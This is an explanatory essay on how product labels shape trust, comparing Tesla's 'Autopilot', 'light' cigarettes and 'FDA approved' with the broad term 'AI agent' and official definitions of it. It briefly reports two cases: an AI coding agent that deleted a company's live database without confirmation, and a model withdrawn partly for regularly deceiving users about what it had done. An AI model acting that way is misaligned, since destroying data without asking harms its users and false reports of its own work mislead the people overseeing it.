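The best-documented case of a name affecting judgments of risk comes from cars. In 2018 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit funded by American insurers, conducted a telephone survey of a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers about five driver-assistance systems then on sale. All five could steer and control the car's speed, but the driver had to keep paying attention.

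In the survey reported in *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020), each driver answered questions about two of the five names, chosen at random. Interviewers told them nothing else about the systems, not even which company made them. According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% of those who heard "Autopilot", the name Tesla used, thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or less for each of the other names. "Autopilot" also had the highest share of drivers who thought each of the other behaviours in the survey was safe, including texting and reading a book. Six percent thought a nap would be safe, compared with 3% for the other systems.

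About 800 people judged each name, so chance can't explain a gap of 15 points. Names were assigned at random, so the gap also can't be due to more reckless drivers being asked about Autopilot. But Autopilot is a famous name, and many respondents had presumably read about Tesla. Some of the 48% may have been thinking of the cars in the news, and others of aircraft. This makes the test realistic for a label that is supposed to carry a reputation, though it can't separate the effect of the word from the effect of what people had already heard about it.

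The names were also a poor guide to how the systems differed. Only one of the five, Cadillac's Super Cruise, let drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods. No more than a third of respondents thought this was safe when given the name "Super Cruise", while almost half thought it was safe when given the name of a system that required hands on the wheel.

#### What owners believe

Tesla objected that the survey did not represent owners of its cars or people who had used the system. The company told Digital Trends (*Study finds motorists overestimate Autopilot's capabilities; Tesla disagrees*) that it gave owners clear guidance, and that anyone who opposed the name "Autopilot" presumably also opposed "automobile".

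Experience and instructions could well correct the first impression a name gives, and Tesla had some evidence that they do. In November 2016, after German regulators called the name "Autopilot" misleading, the company commissioned a survey of 675 German owners. *Tesla to Germany* (Korosec, 2016) reported Tesla's summary that 98% understood what the feature could and couldn't do. In the survey results, puls Marktforschung's *Awareness and utilization of the Autopilot* (2016), 7% said the name had led them to believe the car needed no supervision.

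The order and wording of the survey's questions probably lowered that figure. Owners first answered four questions that spelled out Tesla's warnings, including two that quoted the instruction to keep their hands on the wheel. They then said whether they had understood from these messages that the driver must stay in control, and only after that whether the name had misled them. Few people would admit to having been misled after answering those questions. Even so, the two surveys' results are closer than the argument about them suggests. Believing that a car needs no supervision is an extreme mistake, much like thinking it safe to take a nap, which 6% of the American drivers did. The 48% held the milder belief that they could let go of the wheel. The German survey covered only whether owners knew the rule about keeping their hands on the wheel, not whether they thought it was safe to let go.

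IIHS later surveyed about 600 people who regularly used one of three systems, roughly 200 for each. *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (IIHS, 2022) reports that 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and only 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. These results suggest that even regular users can overestimate what their cars can do.

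If the name were the main influence, Autopilot should have come first. Super Cruise probably ranked above it because it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, and its advertisements showed them clapping along to a song. IIHS attributes the differences between the three groups partly to design and marketing, including the names. The owners also differed in age and sex, and they weren't randomly assigned their cars. The comparison fits Lee and See's view that direct experience weakens general expectations. It also shows that experience doesn't necessarily make people more careful, which is consistent with the research on complacency.

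#### The ruling in California

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) began investigating Tesla's advertising in 2021. In December 2025 it adopted a judge's conclusion that both "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and broke state law. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days. The department put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to stop misusing "Autopilot" before it would suspend the licence to sell (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025).

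Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*, an article from a site openly critical of Tesla, reports that the judge found the name "Full Self-Driving" to be "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". She did not find "Autopilot" plainly false, since an aircraft's autopilot also needs a pilot, but she found that Tesla had used the name's ambiguity to mislead. A reasonable person could conclude that the car did not need their constant attention. Besides the names, the case covered a sentence on Tesla's website about trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

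Tesla's lawyers argued that the Constitution protected its advertising as free speech, and that the department had ignored its warnings to drivers. The company also pointed out that no customer had complained, as Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot* reports. The lack of complaints is weaker evidence than it sounds, because drivers who wrongly think their car can drive without them have no reason to complain until something goes wrong, and usually nothing does. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* reports that a poll Tesla itself presented found about a third of buyers at least partly confused by the names.

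In February 2026 the California DMV announced that it would not suspend Tesla, because the company had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state. The department's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) adds that Tesla had already changed its other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Tesla replaced "Autopilot" with "Traffic Aware Cruise Control", according to KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026). Tesla also sued to overturn the department's finding, arguing that the department had never proved that customers were confused. heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* reports that the company considers the label of false advertiser baseless.

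Comparing Tesla drivers' attention before and after the name change would not isolate the effect of the name, because Tesla also stopped selling Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada at about the same time, in January. The ruling concerned what a reasonable buyer might believe, not whether the name caused anyone to crash.

### "Light" cigarettes

The name "Autopilot" exaggerates what a car can do. The claim about "AI agent" is slightly different, because the good record of checked uses may be accurate, and people go wrong only when they apply it to unchecked ones. The closest parallel to that mistake is the "light" cigarette.

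From 1967 the US Federal Trade Commission used a standard method to measure the tar and nicotine in cigarette smoke. A machine took a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute until the cigarette had burned down to a set length. Manufacturers found they could lower the reading by putting tiny holes in the filter, which diluted the smoke with air. They sold cigarettes with low readings as "light", "mild" or "low tar".

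The machine always puffed in the same way, but smokers used to a certain amount of nicotine tended to make up for weaker smoke by taking bigger or more frequent puffs, and many covered the holes with their lips or fingers without realising it. Suppose the holes halve the tar in each millilitre of smoke, and the machine draws 280 millilitres from a cigarette. A smoker who draws 560 millilitres takes in as much tar as the machine gets from a regular cigarette. The reading on the packet, though accurate for the machine, is half of what this smoker takes in.

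In 1983, Neal Benowitz and colleagues measured cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine, in the blood of 272 smokers and found no clear relationship between its level and the nicotine rating of the brand they smoked. In 2001, the US National Cancer Institute reviewed decades of evidence and found no convincing sign that changes in cigarette design since 1950 had meaningfully reduced disease. Many smokers had switched to light brands because they were worried about their health, and some might otherwise have quit.

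Like the smoking machine's reading, an agent's record under review describes results in one setting, but people use it to predict results in another. The label makes this mistake easier because it leaves out the test conditions. Few smokers knew how the machine puffed, and few people who hear that "AI agents" work well know how many mistakes reviewers removed. Diluted smoke also felt smoother in the throat, so smokers' own experience seemed to confirm the word on the packet. Similarly, a manager who sees only an agent's corrected work gets false confirmation that the agent works well.

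The parallel with light cigarettes isn't exact. Smokers changed their own behaviour in response to the product, much like the reviewers in an earlier section who checked less carefully. A company that gives an agent access to live data has instead removed the checkpoint deliberately. A firm can also count an agent's mistakes in the new setting, while a smoker had no way to measure tar. In 2006 a federal court found that the tobacco companies had knowingly misled people about light cigarettes, whereas the argument about the label "AI agent" doesn't depend on anyone being dishonest.

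#### After the ban

A 2009 US law banned the words "light", "mild" and "low" on cigarette packets from June 2010, unless the government had approved the claim. Manufacturers replaced the words with colours, so Marlboro Lights became Marlboro Gold and Marlboro Ultra Lights became Marlboro Silver. Gregory Connolly and Hillel Alpert reported in 2014 that 92% of smokers could easily identify their usual brand after the change, and that sales of the cigarettes formerly called light had stayed the same.

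Britain banned words such as "light" for cigarettes in 2003. Ron Borland and colleagues (2008) found that British smokers' belief in the benefits of light cigarettes fell sharply at first, during a public information campaign. By 2005 that belief had recovered somewhat, and its overall decline was no greater than in the United States, where the words were still legal.

Apparently people had learned to recognise the category and still did so after its name was gone. Something similar could happen if companies dropped the word "agent" but kept selling the products side by side under names that everyone understood as its replacement. The British results also suggest that the campaign may have done more than the ban, although the two came too close together for their effects to be separated.

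### What people read into "FDA approved"

Official approval is another label that people can trust more than the evidence supports. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug when it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks for a particular use. An approved drug may still have only modest benefits or cause serious side effects.

Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin (2011) surveyed almost 3,000 American adults and found that 39% believed the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, while 25% believed it approves only drugs without serious side effects. In an experiment within the survey, participants chose between a new heartburn drug and one with a longer safety record. Some first read a short explanation that rare side effects may only come to light after a new drug has been on sale for years. Of those who read it, 53% chose the older drug, compared with 34% of those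 who did not.

This result is more encouraging than those on AI warnings. The explanation may have worked better because it identified the missing evidence and offered a clear alternative, though the choice about a drug was hypothetical. A comparable note on a coding agent might state that the agent's success rate comes from work that developers reviewed. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a note would change how companies use agents.

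Prescriptions for unapproved uses are an even closer match. American doctors can legally prescribe a marketed drug for conditions the FDA never considered. David Radley and colleagues (2006) estimated that about 21% of prescriptions for common drugs were for unapproved uses, and that most of those had little or no scientific support. The drug is the same and its approval is genuine, but the trials behind the approval covered a different illness. Doctors may have good reasons to prescribe it anyway, such as when a patient has no better option, so the figure doesn't measure how often the approval misled them.

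A doctor can look up which uses of a drug the FDA has approved. No authority decides which products may be called AI agents, and the name comes with no list of tested uses.

### A name that is too broad

Unlike all these labels, "AI agent" correctly describes both the assistant whose code a developer reviews and the system that can delete a live database. "Full Self-Driving" was false of every car Tesla sold under that name. "Light" was misleading for the same reason on every brand that used it, so smokers would have lost nothing by ignoring it. But high trust may be right for the assistant, so someone who learned to distrust the label "AI agent" would be making a new mistake about much of what it covers.

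A regulator could not deal with "AI agent" as California dealt with "Autopilot". The judge there could compare the name with the car and ask whether it would mislead a buyer. But a company that calls its unreviewed email system an agent has used the word correctly, and any false impression comes from other companies' products. A researcher also cannot simply repeat the IIHS survey with "AI agent" as one of the names, because the question of whether it is safe to leave an AI agent unsupervised has no single correct answer.

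Broad categories matter a great deal when something goes wrong. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that the effects of an accident depend partly on its signal value, meaning what people infer from it about the chance of similar or worse accidents. A train crash that kills many people may cause little lasting disturbance, because everyone understands trains and they learn nothing new from the crash. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody directly, but it led to stricter regulation and greater opposition to nuclear power in general, because people took it as a warning about a technology they found unfamiliar and frightening.

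Roger Kasperson and colleagues built on this idea in 1988 with a framework they called the social amplification of risk. They described how news media, officials and campaigners pass on information about an accident and can strengthen or weaken the public's reaction to it. The consequences can then spread from the people directly affected to the company, the whole industry and sometimes other technologies. The framework is more useful for organising research than for making precise predictions, and in most cases nobody can say how large the "right" reaction would have been.

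An accident's signal value depends on the category people put it in. The headline about PocketOS gave a "Claude-powered AI coding agent" as the cause, which invites readers to reconsider Claude and coding agents. The company's founder put more of the blame on the cloud provider. A headline about a cloud provider erasing a customer's backups would have described the same nine-second event, but readers would have checked their own backups instead.

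Suppose a firm uses 20 AI agents. Eighteen only propose changes for people to review, and two can alter live data. The firm's managers then read a story about an agent that deleted data without confirmation. If they take it as a warning about AI agents and divide their extra checks equally among all 20, nine tenths of the extra effort will go to agents whose work people already review. If they take it as a warning about software that can delete data without confirmation, they will start with the two that can alter live data, and may also find an old script with the same permissions that nobody would call an agent.

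Slovic's account also implies that reactions will change over time. Accidents with a new and poorly understood technology have high signal value, so if an agent deletes a database now, companies may become more cautious about all agents. As agents become as ordinary as trains, a similar accident will probably attract less attention, even if many more agents have access to live data by then.

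## How did "agent" come to cover such different products?

The word "agent" was broad before companies applied it to language models. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) dates the word's first use in AI research to a 1973 paper on programs whose parts act independently. The software developer Simon Willison, in *19 posts tagged “agent-definitions”*, quotes a 1984 interview in which Steve Jobs predicted that computers would become "agents" that anticipate what people want. By the mid-1990s, computer scientists were using the word for so many things that several tried to define it.

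### Agents before language models

*Intelligent Agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995), one of the best-known attempts to define "agent", begins with imagined scenes from the future. In one, air-traffic control systems in several countries negotiate to handle the flights of a neighbour whose own system has failed. In another, a digital assistant learns that a conference has accepted its user's paper, looks into travel without being asked, and presents the cheapest options. The first scene mentions no human controllers, while in the second the traveller still chooses the ticket. The paper uses "agent" for the software in both scenes.

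They then separated two uses of the word. In the weak sense, an agent is a computer system that works without direct human intervention, communicates with other agents, responds promptly to changes around it, and takes the initiative in pursuing goals. In the strong sense, researchers also describe or build the system using ideas normally applied to people, such as belief, intention and obligation. The terms don't describe how powerful a system is, so a weak agent could run a power station while a strong one only suggested meeting times.

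Wooldridge and Jennings warned that "agent" might become a "noise" term that confused researchers, but thought disagreement over its meaning might hardly matter if people were building useful things. In another paper from that period, Jennings noted that the word already covered everything from Microsoft's Tip Wizard, which advised Excel users, to very large expert systems.

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, compared about ten definitions and tried several of them on a payroll program. One definition, from a leading AI textbook, was that an agent is anything that senses its environment and acts on it. A payroll program would qualify if reading its input counts as sensing and printing payslips counts as acting. Franklin and Graesser suspected that each definition was based on the examples its author had in mind.

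Franklin and Graesser defined an autonomous agent as a system that senses and acts on an environment over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, and whose actions affect what it senses later. A thermostat qualifies, because turning on the heating changes the temperature it measures next. A payroll program doesn't, because its output normally has no effect on its later input. A spell checker run on a finished document is typically not an agent, but one that corrects mistakes as someone types might be. Franklin and Graesser admitted that this category was probably too large to be useful by itself, and suggested using additional properties, such as the ability to learn, to divide it into smaller groups.

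They also pointed out that "agent" commonly means either someone who acts or someone who acts for another person with permission, and they based their definition on the first meaning. The second is more useful to a company deciding what software may do unchecked, because it makes the company ask what the owner has permitted.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error, has a more mathematical use of the word. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number called the reward. If the rewards are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the agent learns to choose actions that make

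r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

as large as possible on average, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. In the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, anything the agent can't change at will belongs to the environment. A developer who reviews an agent's code is therefore part of the environment, and so is a live database that nobody is watching. The same mathematics covers both cases. That suits researchers who want general results, and many of their agents only play games or work in simulations, where mistakes do no harm.

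### What developers mean by "agent"

Companies that build on language models mostly define an agent by whether the model or the programmer decides what happens next. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls a system an agent if the model chooses the steps and tools as it goes, and a workflow if programmers lay out the possible paths in advance and the model does some of the work.

LangChain, which makes software for building agents, uses a broader definition. Its post *What is an agent?* requires only that a language model decide the control flow, meaning the order in which a program's steps run. LangChain concedes that a model choosing between two paths would then be an agent, although people usually expect more of one. Ou (2026) kept LangChain's definition in *What is an AI agent?* and described six levels of autonomy. A system's level depends on whether the model decides what a step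 produces, which step comes next, and which steps are available.

*I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025) settles on defining an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model requests an action, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model until the work is done. Willison had earlier collected 211 definitions on Twitter, which Google's Gemini sorted into 13 groups.

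Applied to four simple systems, the three definitions give these answers:

| System | Anthropic | LangChain | Willison | Does anyone check first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model decides which of two departments gets a complaint | Not an agent | Agent | Not an agent | No |
| A fixed script has a model write refund emails, then sends them | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent | No |
| A coding agent proposes a fix for a developer to review | Agent | Agent | Agent | Yes |
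| The same coding agent changes a live database | Agent | Agent | Agent | No |

The definitions disagree only about the first system. None of them separates the last two, and none includes the script, which could promise a thousand wrong refunds before anyone noticed. This is reasonable given their purpose, because developers need to know what controls the steps in order to build and debug a system, while whether anyone checks the output often depends on how a customer sets it up.

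Willison thinks that people who build these systems now mostly mean the same thing by "agent", but that others don't. Business people often mean a replacement for an employee. In October 2025, OpenAI defined an agent for journalists as a system that can "do work independently on behalf of the user", a definition Willison criticized as vague.

Because of this second meaning, a buyer who hears "customer support agent" may expect what they would expect of a person with that job title. Some of their trust would then come from human agents rather than AI coding tools. If an experiment found that people trust a product more when its maker calls it an agent, the researchers would still have to work out which source the extra trust came from.

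### Bent's case for a stricter definition

Bent argues that the word "agent" has become too vague to be useful. She describes two papers from a prominent AI conference. One used "agents" for a hierarchy of language models that make medical decisions, and the other for programs that learn tasks such as hide and seek. She expects this confusion to spread to the public and policymakers and to make research harder to evaluate. Her examples show that usage is inconsistent, but she didn't measure whether the inconsistency had misled anyone.

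She proposes three minimum criteria for an agent:

1. It takes actions that change its environment in a lasting and measurable way.
2. It pursues goals by planning and carrying out several steps, and adapts to its environment.
3. It keeps track of the state of its environment from one interaction to the next.

Simple chatbots fail Bent's test for an agent because they typically change nothing outside the conversation and keep no lasting record of their surroundings. Bent gives each system that passes a rating of threshold, intermediate or advanced on each of five dimensions: interaction with the environment, complexity of goals, consistency over time, learning, and autonomy.

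In Bent's worked examples, a robot vacuum cleaner gets an intermediate rating for autonomy because it can work alone and cope with simple problems. A personal assistant that manages a calendar, plans travel and makes phone calls gets the same rating. Bent assumes that the assistant asks its user to confirm significant decisions, but a buyer still couldn't tell from the autonomy rating that the vacuum can get stuck under a sofa while the assistant can book the wrong flight. The assistant gets a higher rating for interaction with its environment, but that rating depends on how flexible and complex its actions are, not on whether anyone can undo them.

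### Thirty products under one name

Staufer and colleagues did not try to settle the definition of "agent" for their index, described earlier. Instead, they chose 30 products from 95 candidates using several practical tests. For example, each product had to be able to make at least three tool calls by itself and to change things on a computer, not just read them. Twelve were mainly chat products, five worked through a browser or other graphical interface, and 13 were business platforms. The index leaves out tools that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot, so the full range of products sold as agents is even wider.

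Autonomy also varied within products. On the index's five-level scale, Perplexity's ordinary assistant was at level 2 and its Deep Research mode was at level 5. HubSpot's business agents require approval by default, but can run without it when they start automatically.

Nearly all the products use models from the same three families, but only four have safety documentation for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, and two coding agents, OpenAI Codex and Claude Code. Claude Code was the only product with public information on all eight safety topics that Staufer and colleagues looked for, while 25 of the 30 products disclosed no internal safety results. Someone looking for evidence that agents are safe will therefore find a lot of it in coding, where checking is relatively easy.

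#### Agents that email and buy

The personal agents that OpenAI and Meta launched in 2026, Dots and Muse, do very different work. Dots can send email and make purchases through accounts that users connect, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* reports that each dot has its own computer in the cloud. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that when the journalist Casey Newton tried a dot, it drafted an email to a lawyer and turned down a radio invitation that clashed with his schedule. Newton could still correct the draft, but turning down the invitation was harder to undo.

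OpenAI has kept some checkpoints in Dots. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, users choose what their dot may do alone, and the dot tests changes to an app before offering them for review. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives an example in which a dot detects that a television its user bought has dropped in price, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature also need approval. Dots therefore has some checks, but two customers can give the same product very different amounts of freedom.

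#### Do companies use coding to sell other agents?

Anthropic has come closest to doing this openly. In September 2025 it renamed a toolkit for developers from the Claude Code SDK to the Claude Agent SDK, explaining that the software behind its coding agent could power many other kinds of agent. In January 2026 it launched Cowork, which handles office tasks such as sorting files and drafting reports. Anthropic said it built Cowork because people were already using Claude Code for much more than coding.

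These statements rely more on a shared product than on a shared word, and a shared product is better evidence. Anthropic also warned that Cowork might misunderstand instructions and could delete files if told to. However, Anthropic attributes the success in coding partly to automated tests, and that advantage may not carry over to tasks that have no such tests, such as organizing a folder of receipts.

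OpenAI based its case for trusting Dots partly on the model. A day before the launch, it had announced that it was scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had done. Executives reassured the public that Dots would run on GPT-6 Astra, which the company considers much better aligned. OpenAI also promoted Dots for both coding and personal errands. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists debugging computer systems alongside scheduling meetings and arranging travel. Customers who see these tasks together might infer that an agent good at one is good at the others, but a list implies this much less strongly than a direct claim from the company would.

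### Why sellers like the word

One reason is price. Guido Appenzeller, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said companies feel that if they call a product an agent, they can "price it like labor". AIM Research's *AI Agent Confusion Starts With the Word Itself* reports his example of startups that offer to replace a $50,000 worker with a $30,000 agent. He expects prices to fall towards the cost of running the software, which is low for most agents.

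Companies may also earn more when an agent does more without asking. Meta plans to fund Muse, which is free to use, by taking a cut of transactions. That gives Meta a reason to make buying easy, since each request for approval gives the user a chance to change their mind. But people who regret what their agent bought may stop using it.

#### Sharing a reputation

A shared name is also worth most to a seller with no reputation of its own. The economist Jean Tirole's 1996 model of collective reputation helps explain why. In the model, an employer can offer a worker either a valuable job that a dishonest worker could exploit or a safer job that is worth less. Employers know only part of each worker's past, so they also judge workers by their group's behaviour. A newcomer with no past gets the group's reputation, good or bad. A bad reputation can outlast the members who earned it, because new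 members who are offered only the safer job have little to gain from behaving well.

A simple example, which isn't Tirole's, shows how much a newcomer can gain from the name "agent". Suppose a working agent is worth $10,000 to a buyer and a failed one is worth nothing. Buyers know that 90% of agents so far have worked, so they will pay an unknown seller up to $9,000. If that seller's agent works only half the time, it is worth $5,000 on average, and the name lets the seller charge $4,000 more. A seller already known for an agent that works 99% of the time can charge $9,900 without the name.

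The newcomer also bears little of the cost if it damages the group's reputation. Suppose 100 sellers share the name, and one saves $50,000 by leaving out a safeguard. The resulting accidents cost the group $1 million in sales, spread equally. That seller loses $10,000 in sales and comes out $40,000 ahead, while the other 99 lose $990,000 between them.

The employers in Tirole's model are rational, though. They may trust one member of a group too much and another too little, but they are right about the group on average. If they knew that the group's good record came from supervised work, they would take that into account before offering anyone unsupervised work. So the model explains why a seller with no record would want to call its product an "agent", but not why buyers would forget about the missing checks.

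Evidence from other industries suggests that the gains and losses from a shared name can be large. Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau (2001) studied 95 companies that in 1998 and 1999 changed to internet-related names, such as ones ending in ".com". In the ten days around the announcement, their shares gained about 74% more than normally expected. The gain was similar whether or not a company did much business online. But investors in a boom may buy shares because they expect others to want them, so this is weak evidence that customers would trust a product because of its name.

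Jie Bai, Ludovica Gazze and Yukun Wang studied dairy exports after Chinese inspectors found the industrial chemical melamine in several companies' milk products in 2008. The contaminated firms' export revenue fell by 84% relative to the national trend. Uncontaminated firms' revenue fell 64% as much, and those that had passed government inspections did no better than uninspected firms. If buyers of AI reacted the same way, an accident with an unchecked agent would hurt companies whose agents only propose changes for review, and publishing good test results might not protect them.

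#### Vague labels and agent washing

A company in that position might prefer to avoid the label. Nina Granqvist, Stine Grodal and Jennifer Woolley (2013) studied how executives used the word "nanotechnology". Some claimed the label, some distanced their firms from it and others hedged. The firms' technical capabilities alone did not explain these choices. If the same is true of "agent", a company's use of the word is a poor guide to what its software can do.

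Elizabeth Pontikes (2012) studied American software companies from 1990 to 2002, when some market categories had much blurrier boundaries than others. She found that companies in ambiguous categories appealed less to customers but more to venture capitalists, who could see the ambiguity as flexibility. Her results count against the idea that a vague category name wins buyers' trust, but they suggest why a startup might still use one to appeal to investors.

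Some investors are tired of the word "agent." Matt Bornstein, another partner at Andreessen Horowitz, said on a podcast that he would count it as a win if people had stopped using it entirely in five years. Investors may still fund products sold under a label they dislike.

In June 2025 the research firm Gartner complained of "agent washing", in which companies rename chatbots, assistants and older automation software as agents. It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents had genuine ones. That number depends heavily on how "agent" is defined, since LangChain's definition would include many simple products.

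Agent washing can make the agents that do act on live data look safer than they are. Someone who buys a renamed chatbot gets less than the seller promised, but a chatbot that only answers questions can't delete a database, so counting it as an agent lowers the accident rate for agents as a group. Suppose that of 1,000 products called agents, 900 are harmless chatbots and 100 can change live data, and that five of those 100 cause serious damage in a year. The accident rate is 0.5% for the whole group but 5% for the products that can change live data.

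### In defence of a loose word

A broad word can help people in different parts of a young field share ideas, and Bent accepts that flexible definitions can encourage innovation this way. She describes how researchers first added language models to existing reinforcement-learning experiments, to help with planning or language understanding, and later made the models themselves the agents. A common vocabulary presumably made that step easier.

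The AI researcher Andrew Ng has argued that people should stop debating which systems are true agents and accept that systems can be agentic to different degrees. LangChain quotes him with approval. Bent also treats agency as a matter of degree, but she wants a minimum standard too, because she believes the word's current breadth does more harm than good in research. She offers her scheme as an optional tool for researchers.

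A different defence is that a very broad word may carry hardly any trust. In a post from May 2026 that Willison collected, Boris Mann wrote that the phrase "11 AI agents" is about as meaningless as "11 spreadsheets" or "11 browser tabs". People don't trust an unfamiliar spreadsheet just because a different one was correct. If they come to understand "agent" the same way, they will have to ask what each one does. Some already seem to judge agents by the task, like the students who trusted OpenClaw less when it was about to send an email.

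This is more convincing for people who work with several kinds of agent than for those who know only one. Ou observes that vendors use the word for chatbots, researchers for autonomous systems, and engineering teams for almost any automated system they have deployed. An engineer who deals with all three groups soon learns to ask which kind someone means, but a finance director who has heard only about the company's coding agent may not realise that the word has other meanings.

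## What do official definitions of "AI agent" include and leave out?

An engineer can ask a colleague which kind of "agent" they mean, but someone reading a law, a public tender or a government survey has to rely on the definition, if there is one. Several official bodies have written definitions since 2025, and applying each one to the same two cases is an easy way to compare them.

In the first case, a coding agent proposes changes to a company's software, and a developer reads every change before it goes live. In the second, an agent can write to the company's live database, and nobody sees its commands before they take effect. The questions for each definition are whether its wording separates the reviewed agent from the unreviewed one and, if so, whether it does this by the missing review or by something that only tends to accompany it.

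### NIST and changes that last

In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary technical standards, asked companies and researchers how to make agents secure. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus software that gives the model tools for "a range of discretionary actions". "Discretionary" presumably means that the model chooses what to do, which is close to how Anthropic distinguishes agents from workflows. Both of our cases fit this description. NIST adds that people can deploy such systems with little or no human oversight, but its description doesn't require this.

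NIST then limited its request to agents that can affect "external state", meaning persistent changes outside the agent system. This leaves out ordinary chatbots. The reviewed coding agent is in scope if the company's code repository counts as outside the agent system, because the agent's proposed changes are saved there. But someone could argue that only a change to the running product counts, and the developer makes that change by accepting the proposal. NIST didn't settle this, and had little need to in a request for information.

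Persistent changes also differ in whether they can be reversed. A rejected proposal can sit in a repository for years without hurting anyone, while a deletion may persist because nobody has a backup. NIST's condition therefore captures more of the difference between the two cases than a definition based only on who chooses the next step, but not all of it.

NIST did ask about review and reversal, specifically human approval of consequential actions and the state of "undoes, rollbacks, or negations" for unwanted ones. Both topics fall under the nine questions it told respondents to prioritize if they had little time. NIST evidently considers these checkpoints very important, but it treats them as ways to make an agent secure, not as part of what defines one.

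In February, NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) gave a shorter description that leaves out the tools and the persistent changes. It calls agents AI "capable of autonomous actions" and aims to ensure that this generation of AI is "widely adopted with confidence". The confidence NIST hopes for applies to agents as a whole. It might turn out to be deserved, since NIST wants to build it through standards and security tests, including some meant to help consumers compare products. But a buyer who reads only the slogan won't learn that confidence could be deserved in one of the two cases and not in the other.

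### The OECD's two terms

NIST treats "AI agents" and "agentic AI" as names for the same thing, but the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) distinguishes between them. The OECD is a group of mostly rich countries, and many governments have adapted its definition of an AI system. The OECD working paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (February 2026) collected the features that existing definitions mention most often and mapped them to the OECD's own definition of an AI system.

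The OECD's blog post *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes AI agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy, use tools as needed, and adapt to changing inputs. It says agentic AI generally means several coordinated agents that break down tasks and pursue complex goals over long periods. The OECD adds that agentic AI systems are designed for less predictable environments and "to function with minimal human supervision".

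That last phrase seems to draw the distinction we need, but the definition combines it with the number of agents, and the two don't always go together. Suppose one agent plans a software change, another writes it and a third tests it, and a developer reads the result before it goes live. These coordinated agents fit most of the description of agentic AI, except that a person supervises the outcome. The agent that erased PocketOS's database was working alone, as far as anyone has reported. Under the OECD's definitions it would be an AI agent, the simpler of the two categories, even though nothing checked its command before the data was erased.

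In each of our two cases a single agent does the work, so the OECD's distinction classes both as AI agents. Someone who learned that "agentic AI" is the advanced and less supervised kind could easily conclude that a product sold as an "AI agent" is more closely supervised, but that doesn't follow.

Blaming the paper for this would be unfair, because its purpose was to describe how people already use the words. According to the blog post, future typologies could help governments distinguish systems by autonomy, adaptiveness, domain and scale of impact. Those distinctions would be more useful in our two cases than counting agents. The list doesn't include whether anyone can undo an action, though that could be considered part of impact.

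### The European Union

The EU's AI Act doesn't define agents. It defines an AI system, roughly, as a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as recommendations or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. An online summary, *EU AI Act FAQ*, quotes the European Commission's view that this definition and the one for general-purpose models "are sufficient to cover AI agents".

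This means that a company cannot escape the Act by calling its product an agent instead of an AI system. It also means that both of our cases count as AI systems, as do many programs that nobody would call agents.

The Act does mention tools and autonomy elsewhere, as factors the Commission can consider when deciding whether a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. But that decision applies to the model, and the reviewed and unreviewed agents may well run on the same model.

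#### Does a human reviewer make a system less risky in law?

Most of the Act's heavier duties fall on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because its intended purpose is on a list covering eight areas, such as employment, education and critical infrastructure. In May 2026 the Commission published guidelines for applying this test, and a company might have hoped they would treat a system with a human reviewer as lower risk.

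It doesn't. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the guidelines as saying that having a person involved "has no effect on the classification". The reason, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard summarizes it, is that a human reviewer can't change the purpose of a system or the area it is meant for. An agent for sifting job applications is therefore high-risk even if a recruiter reads every application too. (The Act has a separate exception for some minor uses, such as narrow procedural tasks, but having a reviewer is not enough to qualify.)

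Our two cases get the same classification, because neither writing software nor tidying a company's database is on the list. An agent that can delete the bookings of PocketOS's customers without asking anyone would normally not be high-risk, even though the closely supervised recruitment agent is. The classification could change if the database belonged to, say, an electricity network and the agent had a safety function there.

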